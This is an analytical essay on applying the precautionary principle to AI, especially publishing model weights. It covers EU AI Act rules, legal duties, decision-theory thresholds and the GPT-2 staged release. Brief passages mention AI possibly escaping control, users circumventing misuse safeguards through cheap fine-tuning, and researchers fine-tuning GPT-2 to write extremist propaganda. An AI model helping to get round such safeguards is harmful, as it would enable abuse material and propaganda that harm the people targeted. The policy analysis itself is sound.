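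To show that AI is dangerous enough for the precautionary principle to apply, Druzin and colleagues rely on the number of leading researchers who are alarmed. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They compare the situation to that of small island states in the climate negotiations of 1991, whose representative said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is fair on timing, since proof that AI can exterminate people would come too late to be useful. But by 1991 scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide and understood how it traps heat. Researchers who fear extinction through AI have arguments about how a system might escape control, and surveys of what their colleagues believe, but no measured mechanism of that kind. A tribunal that asked only for plausible indications of risk might accept this evidence, but one that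 followed the Commission's communication would want a scientific evaluation first.

It is harder still to show that the principle requires governments to regulate AI, rather than just permitting them to. The Rio wording rules out only one excuse for delay, the lack of scientific certainty. A government that leaves AI alone because regulation is expensive, or because it thinks the money would do more good elsewhere, has not used that excuse. James Crawford, who wrote a standard textbook on international law and later sat on the International Court of Justice, took the principle to mean that precautionary regulation is justified, a weaker claim than that it is compulsory.

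Against this, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2011 advisory opinion in which the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of a state's duty of due diligence. A state that ignored plausible signs of danger would therefore break the law. This is their best authority, but it concerned states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies under a detailed treaty, and AI has no such treaty. They also cite a 2016 EU ruling on electronic cigarettes, under which lawmakers had to act once they learned of serious scientific information about possible risks, but that ruling binds only the EU.

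At one point they go further and say that governments should not let AI products onto the market until the potential adverse effects, including existential ones, are fully understood, which is the super-strong form of the principle. They concede that even a general reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach in a 2010 dispute about pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

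Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but the right to life requires states to protect people from threats that others create, and even from natural disasters. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that they can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held governments responsible for dangers such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. Druzin and colleagues infer a general duty to take precautions against grave but uncertain threats.

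The European cases support this less than they seem to. Engineers know that rubbish tips produce explosive methane and that reservoirs flood, so the authorities were uncertain only about when an accident would happen. But experts dispute whether the danger of extinction through AI is real. In 1997 the same court rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that it exposed them to a specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the UN committee considered rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, to show that a threat need not be imminent. But the committee found no breach of the right to life and ruled against Australia on other grounds. Its explicit endorsement of precaution also concerned environmental damage and climate change.

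Druzin and colleagues therefore make a good case that states may regulate AI before the science is settled, but a weaker case that they must. WTO judges have accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from respected sources, which would help a country defend restrictions on foreign models. If a court did recognise a duty to regulate, states could still choose whether to license closed models, require tests before anyone publishes weights, or limit development. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave that choice open. The duty would matter most for published weights, because states can be responsible for serious harm that activities on their territory cause abroad, and weights published in one country are available in all the others within minutes.

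### Precaution and risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the best-known attempt to put such rules into ordinary legislation. Ethics Unwrapped describes it as an official application of the precautionary principle, yet the Act defines risk as an insurer would, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, Amodio argues that EU lawmakers contradicted themselves by recognising that AI is unpredictable and then setting up risk categories, conformity assessments and industry-led standards that only make sense if experts can know and control the risks.

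Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or operate inside medical devices, must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess their systems against the rules before selling them. Some other providers and users only have to be transparent, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not regulate most other systems.

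This part of the Act resembles ordinary product-safety law. Regulators already know that hiring software can discriminate and that medical devices can fail, so they have little need for a principle about unknown dangers. The bans are closer to precaution because the EU does not require proof of damage in each case.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to August 2028. The EU said technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The postponement does not break the Rio rule, which concerns scientific uncertainty rather than administrative delays, but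 people will wait longer for the protection.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter of the EU AI Act because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Developers' duties under this chapter depend on how they release the model and whether it poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Omnibus did not suspend or defer these duties, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

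| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

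The amended AI Act, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts a developer from appointing a representative only if the licence lets people obtain, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer need not publish the training data, so an open-weight model can qualify. A model whose licence forbids some uses, as Meta's forbids military ones, probably does not qualify. A separate exemption covers finished AI systems under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules.

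The exemptions for models do not apply to those that pose systemic risk. The EU presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of text fragments in its training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both the weights and the fragments raises the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

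The threshold is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this objection when he vetoed a state AI safety bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) says that an earlier draft also covered models likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed the clause under political pressure. Distillation strengthens the objection because it copies a large model's abilities into a smaller one. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

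Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. This is the most precautionary part of the Act, because developers must look for dangers that nobody has yet shown to be real. But no official has to approve the model before release. Developers can rely on a code of practice, and those who don't must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

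These rules do not forbid a company from publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model, but several of the duties have little effect once it does. A developer cannot track incidents on strangers' computers, and protecting weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The Act defines recalling an AI system, in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, as getting it back from users or disabling it, and neither is feasible for weights on private machines. Nearly all the protection for open models therefore depends on what the developer does before publication.

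The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people who have not consented, and an open-source licence does not exempt them. A developer whose system could foreseeably be misused to make such material must have reasonable safeguards and correct them when people get round them. But what the EU considers reasonable depends partly on how the developer distributes the system, and it expects safeguards to withstand foreseeable workarounds that do not involve "significant technical modification". Regulators have yet to settle whether a short, cheap course of fine-tuning counts as significant. If it does, developers of open models will be responsible for much less of this misuse.

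The Act is risk-based legislation with some precautionary rules. It does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, or to purely military systems, so it has little bearing on whether a company should build a dangerous model.

### The case for letting innovation go first

Many American critics think that even this is too much. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends what he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default. Governments should step in beforehand only if somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and should deal with other problems as they arise. The commercial internet largely grew this way. Nobody in 1995 could have proved that search engines or online shops would be safe, and a regulator who demanded such proof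 would have prevented both.

R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* reports that Thierer was alarmed by more than 500 state bills on AI. He singled out the California bill, which would have created a new state division with wide powers over advanced models and, in his account, exposed developers to criminal penalties for other people's misuse. Legislators dropped the division and the criminal penalties before passing the bill, which Newsom then vetoed.

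Thierer's view draws on an older argument by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, which the libertarian magazine *Reason* quotes from his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky thought precaution demanded trial without error. If people must know how something will turn out before they do it, he wrote, "you cannot do anything at all". He also thought that making experiments more expensive leaves people with less knowledge and eventually less safety.

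This argument works well against the super-strong form of the principle but poorly against the Rio wording, which does not require certainty of safety. Trial and error also depends on being able to stop after the error, and a developer cannot withdraw published weights. Thierer's default is sensible for most models, which are too weak for this to matter much. But for the few that might help someone cause a catastrophe, it may not be possible to "deal with it later".

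Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made the economic case against the principle in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. They argued that precautionary rules make AI slower and more expensive to develop, and lower its quality. As a result, they said, fewer people adopt it, consumers pay more and have less choice, the economy grows more slowly, and the country loses ground to rivals such as China. They preferred an innovation principle, which holds that most new technologies benefit society and pose modest risks, so governments should remove barriers to them and add safeguards where necessary.

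The drawbacks are real, but several of the ten follow from the first and are not separate reasons. If rules slow development, one would expect higher prices and weaker growth. Castro and McLaughlin also use the term too broadly. They define precaution as making developers prove that a technology is safe, but then count any policy that treats AI as too dangerous without strict regulation, which would include much ordinary safety law. Most innovations surely do pose modest risks, as they claim, but that does not help a regulator decide whether a particular model is an exception. Some of their advice is compatible with precaution. They want governments to run pilot programmes and to hold AI to the same standard as people, so that a driverless car would only have to match human drivers.

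The EU also has an innovation principle, which an industry group began to campaign for in 2013. The group asked EU institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider new rules, and the Commission adopted the idea as a guideline for drafting laws. Critics regard it as a way for companies to neutralise precaution. If the principle only requires officials to count lost innovation as a cost, it adds little to the communication of 2000, under which they already had to weigh the costs of acting. If it requires them to avoid every such loss, it contradicts the rule that health comes before economic interests. Precaution also has the stronger legal position because, unlike the innovation principle, it is in the treaties.

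One product of this thinking is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision for a limited time before selling them. Under the amended AI Act, every member state must have access to one by August 2027. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines but must still pay for any damage they cause, and officials can stop a test that looks dangerous. A sandbox lets a company learn by trial while the errors are still small. It can help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it offers no supervision after they are published.

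*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, raises a different objection, that legislators designed their frameworks for "big data" AI, which finds patterns in large datasets for a set purpose such as scoring loan applicants. Language models belong to a different computing paradigm, and people can use one model for almost anything. In a related commentary, AEI adds that risk-management tools assume that consequences are known and risks can be quantified. Rules built on these tools may delay the benefits of language models and give the public a false sense of security. AEI would regulate applications case by case.

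AEI's diagnosis is close to Amodio's, but she wants more precaution and public participation, while AEI wants fewer general rules. This diagnosis is a stronger objection to the Act's high-risk tier than to the precautionary principle, which exists for cases where nobody can quantify the risk. AEI also overstates how much law exists by treating the AI Liability Directive as part of the EU's regime, as Ethics Unwrapped does. The directive was only a proposal, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. EU lawmakers had by then added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Act because its original categories did not fit them.

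Regulating applications works when a hospital or a bank deploys a model, because officials know whom to inspect. It does not reach someone who downloads the weights and secretly uses them to attack a hospital. Police can pursue that person after the attack, but beforehand a regulator could have approached only those who trained and published the model.

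## Whether precaution gives an answer when both choices are dangerous

A government can stop attackers from downloading a powerful model by forbidding its publication. But the company that built the model then keeps a capability that nobody else has, and the people who protect hospitals and power stations cannot use it to find flaws in their own software. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all" in such situations, because regulating and not regulating both create risks, and a rule against taking risks forbids both. Other critics had complained instead that the principle leads to bad policies.

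Most of his examples come from medicine, energy and pollution. Some rules deprive people of something that would have saved them. A government that demands years of testing before a drug goes on sale protects patients from side effects, but other patients die waiting for the drug. Other rules lead people to use a dangerous substitute. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost of removing arsenic from drinking water would make people leave local water systems for private wells, which can contain even more arsenic.

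Even a rule without such side effects costs money. Sunstein cited estimates that society loses one life for every $7 million to $15 million it spends on regulation, so a $200 million rule could kill up to 30 people. He did not endorse these figures, but he needed only the possibility that regulatory spending causes deaths, because the version of the principle he was attacking treats a possible harm as reason enough to regulate, even if the evidence is speculative and the expense is great.

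He accepted the weak form as a truism, though a useful one, since in a 1998 poll nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly action on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He also found most of the European Commission's 2000 communication sensible. His objection therefore applies to the Wingspread statement, the super-strong form, and anyone who goes straight from "this might be catastrophic" to "forbid it".

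People make precautionary arguments both for and against publishing a model's weights. Strong precaution forbids publishing them, because that might arm attackers, and also forbids withholding them, because that might leave a few companies or one government with power that nobody else can check. Staged access, in which the developer admits a few vetted users first, carries both risks, because one of those users could misuse the model and the developer still controls it. Withholding a model could also harm patients, if attackers shut down a hospital through a flaw that its staff could have found with a better model. The Wingspread statement covers that harm even if it is read as applying only to health and the environment, and therefore not to concentrated power.

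Sunstein suggested that many people think the strong form gives clear instructions because they look at one risk at a time. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. With AI, most people can picture a hacker with a downloaded model more easily than a flaw that nobody repaired or the slow growth of a company's power. But the same habits can also favour open release, because programmers who already rely on downloadable models may see any restriction as a loss.

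Steel considers several quick replies to the objection and rejects them. One is to ignore any threat that falls below a minimum standard of evidence. This removes fanciful dangers, but the contradiction remains whenever the side effects of the precaution meet the same standard. The philosopher Per Sandin offers another reply, that a precaution always concerns one particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible harm because it is a separate matter. If regulators did so with AI, a cybersecurity agency could forbid publication and a competition authority could demand it, both in the name of precaution.

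A third reply appeals to the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A company that publishes a model that attackers then use has contributed to the attack, whereas a company that keeps its model private has at most failed to help somebody. Steel answers that regulating is itself an action, so a government causes the harm that results from its regulations. The reply may therefore help a company decide whether to publish its own model, but it does not help a government considering a ban.

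### Avoiding the worst outcome

People who fear disaster but have no probabilities can use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, the rule is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 instead of 6.

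The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people use maximin only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and all the outcomes under discussion are realistic. He adapted these conditions from John Rawls. His everyday example was buying insurance, and he thought climate change also met the conditions.

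Gardiner's conditions prevent paralysis because his rule applies only when one option is safe enough, but this also limits its use for AI. Someone who thinks that a published model could help kill millions, and that a company's dominance would be unpleasant but bearable, can use the rule to defend withholding. If they think withholding could also end in permanent tyranny, they cannot use it, since neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. The condition that people care little about gains above this minimum is also hard to meet, because a patient waiting for a treatment that open models might help researchers find cares a great deal about such gains.

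Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. In Steel's description, which is stricter than the encyclopedia's, the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe and requires very little sacrifice. Almost any sensible rule would recommend such a precaution, so the conditions give no guidance for cases where precautions require large sacrifices or are unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the claim that Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. It suggests that a few practices from navigation match them better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

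People have called both maximin and minimax regret precautionary. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible result. The two rules can conflict, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed with an example about a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counted the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Adding the chemical leads at worst to both, or −17, while doing nothing leads at worst to −12, so doing nothing is better under maximin. But doing nothing when the chemical would have worked is 7 points worse than adding it, while adding it in vain is only 5 points worse than doing nothing, so adding it is better under minimax regret.

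Opponents of withholding AI models often reason in line with minimax regret, because they count the discoveries and repairs that people will miss out on. Supporters more often reason in line with maximin. Both sides can claim to be cautious, but Steel points out that a useful principle cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that nobody can assign precise probabilities, so it is wiser to act as if they were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. The difference will matter more as AI tests improve. Better measurements weaken the first reason for pessimism, but someone who holds the second can still refuse a well-measured risk of 1 in 1,000.

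Sunstein (2006) defends a narrower principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, under which governments should take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much they would lose in a catastrophe, and that politicians put off precautions whose burdens come now and whose benefits come much later. He also relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. His position is consistent with his earlier attack on the precautionary principle, where he had already said that a sensible revision would take unlikely catastrophes seriously and weigh all the risks against one another.

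His principle requires an AI regulator to investigate both the risk that someone will use a published model in an attack and the risk that someone will use a private one to seize power. Politicians have reasons to neglect both. Safety rules annoy companies now, but the attacks they prevent may be years away. A government that benefits from a friendly company's lead has little reason to worry about the eventual consequences of that lead. The principle makes either catastrophe harder to ignore, but it doesn't rank them.

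### Steel's tests of consistency and efficiency

Steel thinks proportionality can remove the contradiction if it is defined precisely. The usual definition, that a response should match the size of the threat, helps little when the response is itself a threat. Steel notes that anyone applying the principle has to specify a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, and that each combination produces a different version of the principle. A version is consistent if it does not also recommend against the precaution it is used to justify. Efficiency then means choosing the least costly of the precautions that can be consistently recommended.

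A rule that forbids any action that could possibly lead to a catastrophe contradicts itself here. It forbids publishing a model, because that could possibly help terrorists, and it forbids banning publication, because that could possibly help a tyrant. A rule with a higher standard of evidence, which forbids an action only if credible tests indicate that it would contribute to a catastrophe, can avoid this contradiction. If testers find that a model can guide amateurs through making a dangerous virus, this rule forbids publishing it. The rule probably does not forbid keeping that one model private, because nobody has comparable evidence that doing so would entrench anyone's power. The regulator can then recommend withholding the model, but should also ask whether a less restrictive measure, such as a six-month delay with access for vetted researchers, would be enough.

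The answer depends on how much the regulator wants to restrict. Critics would have much better grounds for predicting concentrated power from a permanent ban on all open weights than from a delay for one model, so the ban might fail the test that the delay passes. Steel's tests therefore favour narrow measures when both choices are dangerous.

Regulators could abuse the approach by demanding ever more evidence until nothing qualifies. Steel prevents this with his most basic rule, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his procedure is to choose a safety target first and then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids contradiction. Sometimes the evidence for both dangers is equally good, so no standard works and the principle cannot justify the precaution. Steel mentions pre-emptive war as a possible example.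 Yudkowsky's proposed air strikes on data centres might be another.

### A threshold for imperfect tests

Steel's tests do not settle how much evidence is enough when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, answers this with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers developed to help radar operators decide whether a blip was an aircraft. The theory combines the quality of the evidence and the harm each mistake would cause in a single calculation.

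Suppose that a new AI model is either harmless or dangerous, with probabilities P₀ and P₁ before testing. Testers give it a score, x, for how dangerous it appears. The tests are noisy, so the scores of harmless models form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of dangerous models form a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher score. d′ is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the scores can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. The regulator restricts every model that scores above a threshold, x\*, and has to decide where to set it.

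Each decision has one of four results, and each result has a cost:

| | Regulator permits publication | Regulator restricts publication |
|---|---|---|
| Model is harmless | C_TN (true negative) | C_FP (false positive, or false alarm) |
| Model is dangerous | C_FN (false negative, or missed danger) | C_TP (true positive) |

If a model is harmless, restricting it instead of permitting it costs society an extra C_FP − C_TN. If it is dangerous, permitting it instead of restricting it costs an extra C_FN − C_TP. Now take a model that scores exactly x. Let f₀(x) be the height of the harmless curve at that score and f₁(x) the height of the dangerous one. The expected cost of wrongly restricting the model is proportional to P₀ × f₀(x) × (C_FP − C_TN), and the expected cost of wrongly permitting it is proportional to P₁ × f₁(x) × (C_FN − C_TP). The regulator should restrict the model when wrongly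 permitting it would cost more, which means when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (P₀ / P₁) × (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP).

The left side is the number of times likelier the score is for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. For these bell curves it equals e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2, where e is about 2.718. Taking natural logarithms, written ln, of both sides and solving for x gives the threshold:

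x\* = (1/d′) × [ln(C_FP − C_TN) − ln(C_FN − C_TP) + ln(P₀/P₁) + d′²/2]

The threshold for restricting a model falls when failing to restrict a dangerous one becomes more harmful, so the regulator restricts more models. The threshold rises when restricting a safe model becomes more harmful or when dangerous models become rarer.

In an example with invented numbers, one model in 20 is dangerous, so P₀/P₁ is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000, and correct decisions cause none. With weak tests (d′ = 1), the threshold is 0 − 6.91 + 2.94 + 0.5, or about −3.46. Nearly all harmless models score above that, so the regulator restricts them. Better tests (d′ = 3) raise the threshold to 0.18, which lets more than half of the harmless models go ahead while the regulator still restricts almost every dangerous one.

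Suppose the tests are weak again and restriction itself does 600 units of harm by concentrating power, whether or not the model is dangerous. A false alarm then does 601 units of harm. Restricting a dangerous model does 600, which reduces the harm by only 400 from the original 1,000. The threshold becomes 6.40 − 5.99 + 2.94 + 0.5, or about 3.85, and the regulator restricts almost nothing.

| Invented case | d′ | x\* | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models restricted |
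|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests, restriction cheap | 1 | −3.46 | 99.97% | More than 99.99% |
| Better tests, restriction cheap | 3 | 0.18 | 43% | 99.8% |
| Weak tests, restriction costs 600 | 1 | 3.85 | 0.006% | 0.2% |

A loss far below 600 units would be enough to change the policy. Permitting every model leads to an average loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units. Restricting every model leads to an average loss of 0.95 units plus the loss from restriction itself, so the two blanket policies are equally good when the loss from restriction is about 49. At that value the best threshold is about 0.5, and the regulator restricts 31 per cent of harmless models and 69 per cent of dangerous ones. With the original losses, reducing the share of dangerous models from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 has the same effect. Two people who agree about the tests can therefore disagree completely about policy because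 one puts the loss from concentrated power at 5 units and the other puts it at 500.

Kaivanto uses these results to reconcile the weak forms of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle. When a missed danger would do enough harm, the regulator should restrict a model whatever current tests show, and has no reason to wait for better ones. Kaivanto calls this a red light and identifies it with weak precaution. When a false alarm would do enough harm, the regulator should permit the model whatever the tests show. Kaivanto calls this a green light and identifies it with the weak innovation principle. In the amber range between them, the regulator waits and monitors. The two principles don't conflict because they apply to different combinations of harms and probabilities.

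The calculation also resolves Sunstein's objection, because the dangers a restriction creates count against restricting and the dangers of publication count against permitting it, so the regulator has to consider both. The regulator must also specify a restriction before calculating, since a six-month delay and a permanent ban have different consequences. Kaivanto would have regulators calculate a threshold for each possible measure and then choose the qualifying measure with the greatest net benefit.

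The formula works only if the harms it compares are finite. Someone who follows Jonas in refusing to stake humanity for any benefit in effect treats the harm from a missed danger as infinite, and will restrict every model that has any chance of being dangerous. If restriction could also lead to infinite harm, such as the permanent loss of genuine human life under a tyranny, the formula subtracts one infinity from another and gives no answer, which is the paralysis objection in mathematical form.

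Distrust of the testers produces extreme positions even when all the possible losses are finite. People who do not believe the testers treat d′ as 0, so test results no longer affect their decision. Anyone who thinks missed dangers cause even slightly greater losses overall than false alarms will then want to restrict everything, and anyone who thinks the opposite will want to restrict nothing. Kaivanto expects this polarisation wherever the public stops trusting science. Independent testing can therefore narrow the disagreement about open models even if nobody changes their mind about the losses, as long as both sides trust the testers.

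The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's review of past regulation, in which governments repeatedly acted too late on real dangers and people suffered serious and lasting harm. The supposed cases of excessive precaution, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin, were mostly mild and easy to reverse. This record supports treating missed dangers as much worse than false alarms. But a ban on publishing advanced AI would affect far more people than a warning label, and the record includes nothing like concentrated control of AI. The figure of 1,000 also needs evidence, which for AI has to come from what attackers have actually done with open models.

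Attributing all the harm of concentrated power to one decision is also misleading, because withholding a single model would not make a company all-powerful. But a regulator who counts only the small harm from each decision may correctly withhold a hundred models in turn and end up with a concentration of power that no individual calculation included. Regulators therefore have to set the threshold for the overall policy as well as for each model.

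### Which choice can be undone

Option value is another argument for withholding. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, in an article on whether to develop wilderness. A government that leaves a forest standing can still fell it next year, but it cannot reverse the felling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government that is unsure what the forest is worth and expects to find out should give the reversible choice some extra value, even if it is not particularly averse to risk. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, builds on this a precautionary principle under which regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for the option of preventing it later.

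The argument fits published weights well because nobody can recall them. In the invented example, suppose the better tests will be ready in a year. A regulator who must make a final decision now should restrict nearly everything, at an average loss of 0.95 units per model, compared with 50 for publishing everything now. A regulator who can hold models back and decide next year will restrict 43 per cent of harmless models and miss 0.24 per cent of dangerous ones, at an average loss of 0.53. Being able to wait is therefore worth about 0.42 units per model, and waiting is better than a permanent ban as long as the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

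The economist Christian Gollier and colleagues extended the theory in 2000 to actions that add to society's future risk, such as releasing emissions that build up over time. According to Kaivanto, they found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter limits early on, but only under certain assumptions. One such assumption is that people's prudence, a measure of how much more they save when the future is uncertain, is at least twice their aversion to risk. Without an assumption of this kind, people who expect to know more later may reasonably take more risk now because they trust that they can correct their course. Developers could not count on doing that after publishing a model's weights.

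Keeping an option open also has value only while someone can learn from waiting and still use what they learn. A company that withholds a model but runs no tests gains nothing from the delay. If a rival publishes a similar model after three months, nothing the company learns later can help it keep the capability from attackers.

Supporters of open release can reply that withholding destroys options too. Economists have made the same point about the climate, where waiting is the irreversible choice because greenhouse gases emitted in the meantime stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. A small group's control of AI might build up in a similar way. Whether that control would be as permanent as publication depends partly on what "irreversible" means. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards, and he distinguishes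 the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique and irreplaceable.

Publishing weights limits later choices more clearly than leaving control with a few firms. Several parties can usually end that control. The firms can publish their models, a competitor can overtake them, or a legislature can force them to share access. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, when it dominated the country's oil industry. Such remedies may take decades and do a lot of damage along the way, but they remain available as long as governments have power over companies and voters have power over governments.

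If the people in control used AI to replace the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal to obey has brought down many past rulers, their control might last as long as published weights and could do more lasting harm. A published model remains available forever, but the danger from it may fade as defenders repair their systems and use newer models. A regime that can remove all its opponents has no comparable reason to weaken. People would also lose the ability to govern themselves, which would be a unique loss in Sunstein's sense.

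A monopoly is easier to undo than the publication of a model, but a tyranny may be at least as hard to undo. Withholding one model for a few months is very unlikely to produce a tyranny, so the argument from reversibility favours waiting in that case. The argument weakens as delays stretch into years and companies withhold more models. The company also decides whether to publish later, and it may prefer never to, because exclusive access is profitable. The public gets the full benefit of a delay only if someone outside the company can end it, for instance under a rule that restrictions lapse unless a regulator renews them.

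Regulators need to learn during the delay, and a regulatory sandbox is one way to do so. Kaivanto explains sandboxes using the same calculation. Because the trial is small and short, neither kind of mistake can do much harm, and the product stays in the amber range while the regulator watches. A bank might test a loan-scoring system on a few hundred customers for six months. The regulator can list what might go wrong, estimate the harm from each mistake, and require changes before the bank offers the system to everyone.

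Kaivanto thinks this works for specific applications but not for the general-purpose models behind them. For example, a hospital's diagnostic assistant can go into a sandbox even if the model it runs on cannot. Careless users will misuse a general-purpose model by accident, malicious users will look for harmful uses, and either group may combine it with other tools. Nobody can list all the ways people will use it, so nobody can estimate the harm from all the possible mistakes.

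The threshold formula has the same limit because it depends on estimates of the same losses. A regulator can still use it for one well-defined danger, such as help with making a virus, because specialists can test for that danger and estimate the harm. But publishing the weights makes all the model's capabilities available at once, including those nobody thought to test. An estimate based on the virus alone therefore gives only a minimum for the harm from a missed danger, and the regulator's list of benefits will be incomplete for the same reason.

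## The case for withholding a model until it is shown to be safe

Nobody can list everything people might do with a general-purpose model, so supporters of withholding want its developer to bear the burden of proof. A company that hopes to publish a powerful model would first have to produce evidence that publication is safe enough. Until then, it would keep the model private or limit access to vetted users. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, though it doesn't require certainty. Regulators would apply it to one model at a time, so a weak model could pass quickly, and a developer whose model failed could improve it and try again. Supporters also argue that waiting is valuable because it preserves the choice to publish later.

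### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write several coherent paragraphs, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

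The researchers knew that other laboratories could copy the model, so they hoped only to gain time for discussion. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an appeal to OpenAI to release the model. It also published *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the company and argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

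OpenAI then published larger versions in steps, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the unpublished versions. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had selected some of the samples by hand. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on.

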